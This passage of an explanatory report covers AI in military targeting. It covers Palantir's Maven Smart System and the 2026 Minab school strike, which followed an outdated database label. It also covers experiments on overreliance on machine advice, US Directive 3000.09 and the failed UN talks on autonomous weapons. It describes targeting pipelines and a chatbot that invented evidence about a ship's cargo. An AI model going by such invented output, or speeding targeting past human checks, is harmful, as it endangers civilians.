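Airbus showed a model of its own Wingman drone in 2024, but to have a drone ready sooner, it is fitting its mission software to the Valkyrie, a small jet from the American company Kratos. In 2025 it aimed to have the combination ready for the German air force by 2029. Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, teamed up with Anduril to offer a European version of the Fury. Helsing, whose software flew the Swedish Gripen, presented a four-tonne jet, the CA-1 Europa, and planned a first flight in 2027. France is developing the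 successor to nEUROn separately.

Other countries are joining foreign programmes. The Netherlands formalised a partnership in April 2026 to acquire prototype American CCAs, according to the U.S. Air Force (2026). Italy's Leonardo has a joint venture with Baykar. Britain cancelled its own programme, Mosquito, reportedly over cost and efficiency.

Buying a foreign airframe and adding European software is probably the quickest way to get a usable aircraft, and it keeps the tactics under European control. But it does less for independence, because Washington could still withhold engines or spare parts. The larger risk is that each country pays to develop a drone for its own fighter and then, like Australia, orders too few to make it cheap.

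## Maven in the Iran war: software that proposes targets

In the Australian missile test, a fighter crew identified one target and a radar-plane crew approved one shot. A large air war needs thousands of such decisions, and American forces now prepare many of them with software called the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It combines intelligence from drones, satellites and other sources and proposes targets. It is a decision-support system, so people still decide whether to attack. American forces used it from the first day of the war with Iran, 28 February 2026. That day, missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

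### From drone video to a target list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. A dozen Reaper orbits, about as many as flew over Iran, produce 288 hours of video a day. Watching all of it once would take 36 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of it shows nothing of interest. Maven was first used to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in video from the campaign against Islamic State, so that analysts could skip to the useful parts.

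Google supplied some of the early software but did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which does much more than sort video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

The details are secret, but an image from a drone goes through roughly these steps:

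1. Detection: a neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each object it recognises and adds a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.82".
2. Location: software calculates the object's coordinates from the aircraft's position, the camera angle and a terrain map. At a distance of 10 km, an error of half a degree shifts the result by almost 90 metres.
3. Merging: software compares the object with radar tracks, intercepted signals and database records, and works out which of them describe the same thing. A mistake here can turn one launcher into two.
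4. Ranking: software sorts the candidates by the commander's priorities, for example with missile launchers above supply trucks.
5. Pairing: software suggests an aircraft or missile that can reach the target in time with a suitable warhead.
6. Approval: a person sees the picture, the coordinates and the suggested weapon on a screen, and accepts the target, rejects it or passes it on.

Detection is harder when targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as launchers will report 18 real launchers and about 100 false ones. Engineers can reduce false reports by raising the confidence score needed for a report, but then the software misses more launchers.

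Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The current version is probably better, but these are the most recent figures in the public accounts of the war.

Many targets, such as barracks, radar stations and command posts, are already in intelligence databases, so the software skips the detection step and takes their labels from the records. For these targets, the age of the record matters much more than the quality of the object detector.

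### More than 1,000 targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Maven reportedly also used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The difference may be small in practice, since a point of interest can become a target a few steps later.

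Elon Musk's language model, Grok, was apparently involved as well as Claude. In a lawsuit about one of Musk's data centres, the Trump administration said it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*. "Enable" could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets, and the administration had a reason to stress Grok's importance because it was defending the data centre.

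The speed of targeting did not decide the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Maven can add targets to a list, but it cannot determine whether destroying them all will end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

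### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school started sending the children home after learning that war had begun. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile also hit the area where staff had taken some of the children for shelter.

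Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although O'Connor describes the school as all-girls.

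The weapons were two Tomahawks, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Tomahawks are cruise missiles that fly to coordinates chosen in advance, so neither a drone nor an autonomous weapon carried out the strike. The school was not a dynamic target, because it was on the list before the missiles were launched.

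The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Torpey gives the main dates:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
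| 2019 | An American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| 2026 | Staff entered the site into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day |

The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the basic problem was that the record had not been updated after the site changed.

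The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to reverify old intelligence. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency".

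The Defense Department had lost most of the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Fewer than 20 remained across the department, and CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the site before the strike.

### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. However, an official told Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost immediately that the school had been hit. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

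The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. The investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, and officials later told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

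President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. He later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that anyone could reach a firm conclusion. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

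Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). None of these statements describes what that person saw on the screen or how long they had to look at it.

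### How much was Maven's fault?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven had contributed to the error. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists AI-assisted targeting among several contributing factors.

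Both accounts can be right. People created the false label and failed to correct it, so the target did not originate with Maven. But some users expected Maven to flag outdated records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. Relying on the software may have led them to believe that somebody had checked the record when nobody had.

The United States has made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but used a faulty method to find its address, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old location. An intelligence officer raised doubts beforehand, but the attack went ahead. The agency was the only target the CIA proposed on its own in that campaign, so this kind of mistake can also happen when targets are chosen slowly.

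Palantir's defence is therefore reasonable for the data but weaker for the product, because a system that recommends targets from old records should show users how old those records are. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies and reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies.

The alerts reported by CNN complicate the case against Maven. If commanders saw a clear warning and went ahead, better software would not have helped much. If the alerts were in a separate database and did not appear beside Maven's recommendation, the screen's design was part of the problem. The Pentagon could settle which of these happened by publishing a record of what each reviewer saw.

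### How long people had to decide

The number of strikes alone doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them. The average time for each review also depends on how many people were working and for how long:

time per target = review teams × hours worked ÷ targets reviewed

A "team" here means everyone needed for one approval, such as an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. The military has not published the number of teams, so the inputs below are assumptions.

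| Review teams | Working time | Targets reviewed | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 24 hours | 2,000, half of them rejected | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 30 days of 12 hours | 2,000, half of them rejected | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The longest time is 75 times the shortest, although the number of strikes is the same. The time spent on each target therefore can't be calculated from the number hit in a day. American and Israeli forces hit 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every 86 seconds, but planners normally prepare fixed targets days ahead, and they had time to do so before this war.

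But people may have spent less time than they had available. According to Torpey, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmations.

Staff cuts left CENTCOM's civilian-harm team with one of its original ten members. If that person had spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 167 hours, or two weeks of 12-hour days. The full team could have done it in about a day and a half.

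Dynamic targets create a different problem because some must be handled within minutes. General Caine counted more than 4,000 in the six weeks before the ceasefire, or about 100 a day. Ten teams working round the clock would have almost two and a half hours for each on average, but a launcher that is about to drive away may leave them only ten minutes, and several can appear at once.

The Army has aimed for a much higher speed. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

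Some decisions to reject a target take only seconds, so an average of 72 seconds need not be reckless. A sensible commander would approve the obvious cases quickly and save time for the doubtful ones. If ten teams divide 1,000 targets over 24 hours and spend eight minutes on each of the 900 easy ones, they have 72 minutes for each of the other 100. But somebody has to know which cases are doubtful, and a site that the database labels as a Revolutionary Guard base looks easy even if the label is wrong.

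### Experiments on machine advice

Experiments can test how people treat advice from software, which is hard to observe in a secret targeting process. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described as more or less reliable, and could change their answers.

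People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the adviser was described also mattered. The results suggest that a short introductory course could make officers more likely to over-rely on Maven, at least at first. But the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

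*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested decisions closer to those in a drone strike. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants briefly saw pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After a robot gave its assessment, they could change their answers.

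The robot's opinions were random, but participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than guessing. The task was deliberately confusing, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory. Trained analysts with time to look again would probably do better. But participants could not check who was right, which is an important similarity to a hurried approval.

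Professional training does not remove the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received training in AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial was small, however, and tested diagnosis rather than targeting.

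It may help if a targeting system asks analysts to describe a site from recent images before it shows them the database's label. In experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases, and wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled them more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An analyst who had written "playground" would at least have had to explain why the site was a military base. The extra step is only a partial remedy, because it would take longer and Holbrook's participants often gave in even after making their own choice.

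Overreliance can cancel out the benefits of better software. Suppose staff propose 1,000 targets without software and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so ten remain. If software halves the number of wrong proposals to 25, but reviewers trust it and catch only 30%, about 18 errors remain. If reviewers had stayed as careful, only five would remain.

### The case for accuracy and restraint

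The same example shows that software could help prevent targeting errors if people kept checking. A computer could easily have caught the Minab error, because the school appeared on a public map. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for software that automatically compares targets with services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person for review.

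Such a check would take little time. If it flagged 100 out of 1,000 targets for being near a school, a hospital or a mosque, and each took half an hour to review, ten teams would finish in five hours. Public maps also contain mistakes, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a real base. But a flag would only require someone to look again, and in Minab a satellite image from 2018 would have been enough.

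People also make errors that software does not. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The passengers might have survived if the crew had paid closer attention to the computer.

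Software could also make restraint easier. It can block a target until someone enters the date of the latest image, or record who dismissed a warning and why. It doesn't get tired. Commanders could use the hours it saves on target lists to watch a site for longer or wait until people have left, but in February they used much of that time to strike faster.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military tasks can repeat this error faster. In Lewis's view, whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis said militaries don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

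That is a fairly strong argument for changing what the software does instead of abandoning it. Feldstein's concern is harder to answer with a new feature. When software combines so much of the intelligence, a single design flaw can affect many targets at once, and people have very little time to notice. If a flaw made the records for 1% of targets look newer than they are, 130 targets in a campaign of 13,000 would have misleading dates.

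Language models add the risk of invented evidence. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded it. Checking the claim against old databases would not necessarily catch the error. The analyst would have to look for the original report behind the claim and find that there wasn't one.

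CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new checks could prevent another Minab, but reviewers may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to attack. CENTCOM could test for this by planting errors, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, in practice target lists and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without the software.

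## Rules on human control of weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It would not have required a special review of the Minab strike, because the Tomahawks flew to coordinates that people had approved, and Maven, which recommended the target, is not a weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

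The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that selects and engages targets by itself. This definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as a person picks the target.

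US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2023) object that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. American officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that no single level suits every weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets leaves no time for a person to decide about each one, while a drone that searches an area for hours usually leaves time to decide about each target.

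A commander can also exercise the human judgement early, when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

US policy requires senior defense officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. It needs a second round of approvals before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

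Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review if they have no autonomous mode. DefenseScoop (2023) lists the other exemptions, all of which cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people:

- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

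Senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". No public reports mention a waiver in 2025 or 2026, but the Pentagon discloses little about these reviews, so this is only weak evidence that none was granted.

Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must check it again after significant software changes. The X-62A's 27 intercepts of a known training jet would only begin to meet this standard.

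The directive sets no maximum error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a fighter's software misidentified fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Most of those trials would have to take place in a simulator, so the result would depend on how realistic the simulated decoys and airliners were.

### A revision that was due in September

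The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A national security memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a Xinhua report citing The Washington Post (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The government had not published a new version by late September, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, although officials could already be working from an unpublished draft.

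Noah Tan would update the definitions instead of replacing them (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Congress may also set rules. A Senate panel approved its own in July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and if they became law, the Pentagon could not rewrite them in 90 days.

### Three missions under the directive

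Three invented missions show what the 2023 text allows:

| Mission | Who selects the target | Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reaper crew fires a Hellfire at a missile launcher | the crew | semi-autonomous at most | no |
| An uncrewed fighter fires missiles that a pilot approves one by one | the pilot | semi-autonomous | no, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| An uncrewed fighter attacks any hostile aircraft in a zone | the software | autonomous | yes, unless waived |

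A Reaper strike is the easiest case because the crew picks the target and guides the missile. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones, and the current version does too.

In the second mission, an F-22 pilot sees two aircraft on the screen and orders the drone to attack the leading one. The drone works out an approach and fires. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone may finish the attack on that aircraft, but the directive requires a design that stops it from choosing the other aircraft on its own.

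In the third case, the pilot tells the drone to attack any hostile aircraft in a box 100 km wide for the next half hour. That makes the drone an autonomous weapon, but the directive lets the Air Force use it if the officials approve the design and the tests go well. The pilot's choice of the box, the time limit and the type of target could count as the appropriate level of human judgement.

The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every weapon release from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft is therefore stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could withdraw it. The drone might not need the senior review if the pilot supervised it and let it fire only at aircraft attacking it, because the exemption for defending drones could then apply.

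### The UN draft

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

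The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It still covers a weapon if a person sets the parameters of its targets, so it includes the zone mission.

The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons and uses, it says states "should" restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time and prevent the software from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement.

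Limits on time and area matter because the pilot's knowledge goes out of date. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute. At the start of a half-hour mission, the pilot would have to account for every aircraft within 450 km of the box's edge to be sure that none could stray inside before the mission ended. For a two-minute mission, 30 km would be enough.

In September 2026, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, clarified that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to UN transcripts of the session. A pilot who picks out a particular formation of four aircraft for the drone to attack has selected the targets. If the pilot names a category, such as hostile fighters, and the drone finds members of it, the drone has selected the targets.

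The group then cut the text heavily on its last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relies on The Washington Post, the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's Tan adds that the two countries removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for considering ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to the closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

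Several of the deleted safeguards resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive, so Washington may have accepted their substance but wanted to keep them as a policy it could change by itself. The clause on human review would have come closest to addressing the problem at Minab, although a reviewer with an outdated record could still have approved the school as a target.

The group adopted the shortened text by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while Austria said it was well below its expectations, according to transcripts in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

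### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November had to decide what to do with the draft. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

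*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little of this support survived. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

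States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Russia seems to bear most of the blame for the conference's last night. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared the day before the conference ended, and Løvold names only Russia as refusing the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both Russia and the United States, which is fair for the process as a whole because American diplomats helped weaken the text in September and again in November.

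The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on autonomous weapons without consensus, but these resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, it voted 152 to 4 to express concern about the weapons and request a report on them. A year later, it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York. The United States supported both resolutions. In November 2025, the assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

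### Where the main parties stand

| Party | Does it want new binding rules? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | yes | ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others |
| Austria, South Africa, Switzerland, Panama | yes | start negotiations on the basis of the draft |
| France | open to negotiating | combine prohibitions with regulation |
| China | for a narrow class of weapons | develop rules by consensus |
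| India | not yet | continue discussions and avoid stigmatising the technology |
| United States | no | clarify how existing law applies |
| Russia | no | let each state choose its own form of human control |
| Turkey | no | keep any text as a non-binding framework |

In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning weapons that are lethal, work without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning. A weapon would apparently need all five features to be banned, which makes the proposal less strict than it sounds. It would not cover the GJ-11 or the fighter in the zone mission if they could be shut off after activation.

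Turkey's reservations matter more because it makes the Kızılelma. It told the group that references to control should not require constant direct human control, and that drones should be allowed to perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters a person has approved, which could allow a drone to return fire on its own.

### The arguments for a ban

The case for banning autonomous weapons is strongest for those that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk killing protected people. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight can gain legal protection within a second. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

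Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that frightened soldiers also kill people who are surrendering, and that software does not fire out of fear or revenge. Russia told the UN meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This may prove true for some weapons, but the public tests of uncrewed fighters provide no evidence for it because they hardly involved telling friend from foe, let alone recognising surrender.

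Many campaigners also think it is morally wrong, however good the software, for a machine to kill someone when nobody has made a decision about that person. But an artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't make a decision about each person in it either. The practical argument about surrender is easier to defend, and it is enough to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Even the Red Cross's proposals would probably allow the zone mission. They would limit autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but only until it returns to civilian use, and software could easily miss the change. A fighter aircraft remains a military objective wherever it is, although it usually has a person inside.

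A ban on all weapons that select targets would cover the zone mission. Few governments want one because it would also cover the automatic defences that navies and armies have used against incoming missiles for decades.

### Regulation or existing law

The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. These duties apply to people, so a commander who sends a drone into a busy air corridor knowing that it cannot recognise airliners breaks the law even without a new treaty.

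Responsibility is harder to assign if everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the drone in the zone mission shoots down an airliner with a faulty transponder. The pilot relied on approved software, the testers followed the rules, and the programmers never saw this combination of signals. The state would still be responsible, but a court might find that no individual had committed a crime. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states want new rules partly to close such gaps.

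Human decisions do not guarantee accountability, though. The crew of a US warship chose to fire on the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the United States later paid compensation, but none of the ship's crew stood trial. A better argument for regulation is that existing law doesn't specify how much human control is enough. One air force could require a pilot to approve each missile, another could let a weapon hunt for targets in a 100 km box for half an hour, and both could claim to have taken all feasible precautions.

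Binding limits on time, area and targets would narrow that gap while still letting drones act quickly. A drone permitted to fire for two minutes within a small area would not have to wait for a pilot to approve each shot, and the pilot would still know roughly what was in that area.

The main weakness of rules on human control is that compliance is hard to verify. Turning the second mission into the third might take only a software update, and inspecting the aircraft's exterior would not reveal the change. But the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspections either, and armies have largely kept to it. Drones could also record who selected each target, which would help investigators after an attack if the government handed over the records.

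Some governments fear that a treaty on AI weapons would go further than the current law of war. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria replies that adding to the law is the states' job, and that the treaty on cluster munitions did so. Countries negotiated that treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after talks there had stalled. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on AI weapons will also have to negotiate outside the CCW.

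South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty could still influence what smaller countries buy and what manufacturers can export, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced uncrewed fighters.

The case for binding regulation is better than the case for relying on existing law, mainly because a limit such as "two minutes and 30 km" is much clearer than "feasible precautions". The Red Cross has kept pressing for rules since the conference failed. On 24 November, its president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

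### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Software suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

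The courts have since reached different conclusions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes two parallel designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

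The rulings concern different laws, so both could in principle stand, but they conflict on whether the government was punishing a critic or protecting itself from an unreliable supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

The government has a reasonable argument that it should decide, rather than a software company, because voters can remove a president but not the company's directors. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not change or disable a program during an operation. These are good reasons to buy software from another company or insist on a version the supplier cannot alter, but weaker ones for designating a company as a risk after it asks for limits in a contract.

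Anthropic's condition on weapons would also have been stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review. If suppliers cannot set such limits, the public has to rely on the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and on any laws Congress passes. A company's limits are weak protection too, because the military can turn to a competitor that sets none.

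### The British proposal

On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

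Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal covers much more than weapons. The G20 includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey, which makes it a useful place to seek a common principle. But Russia already accepts human control of weapons in principle and insists that each state should decide what that means. A compact that repeated the principle without defining human control would still allow the pilot in the zone mission to draw the same box.
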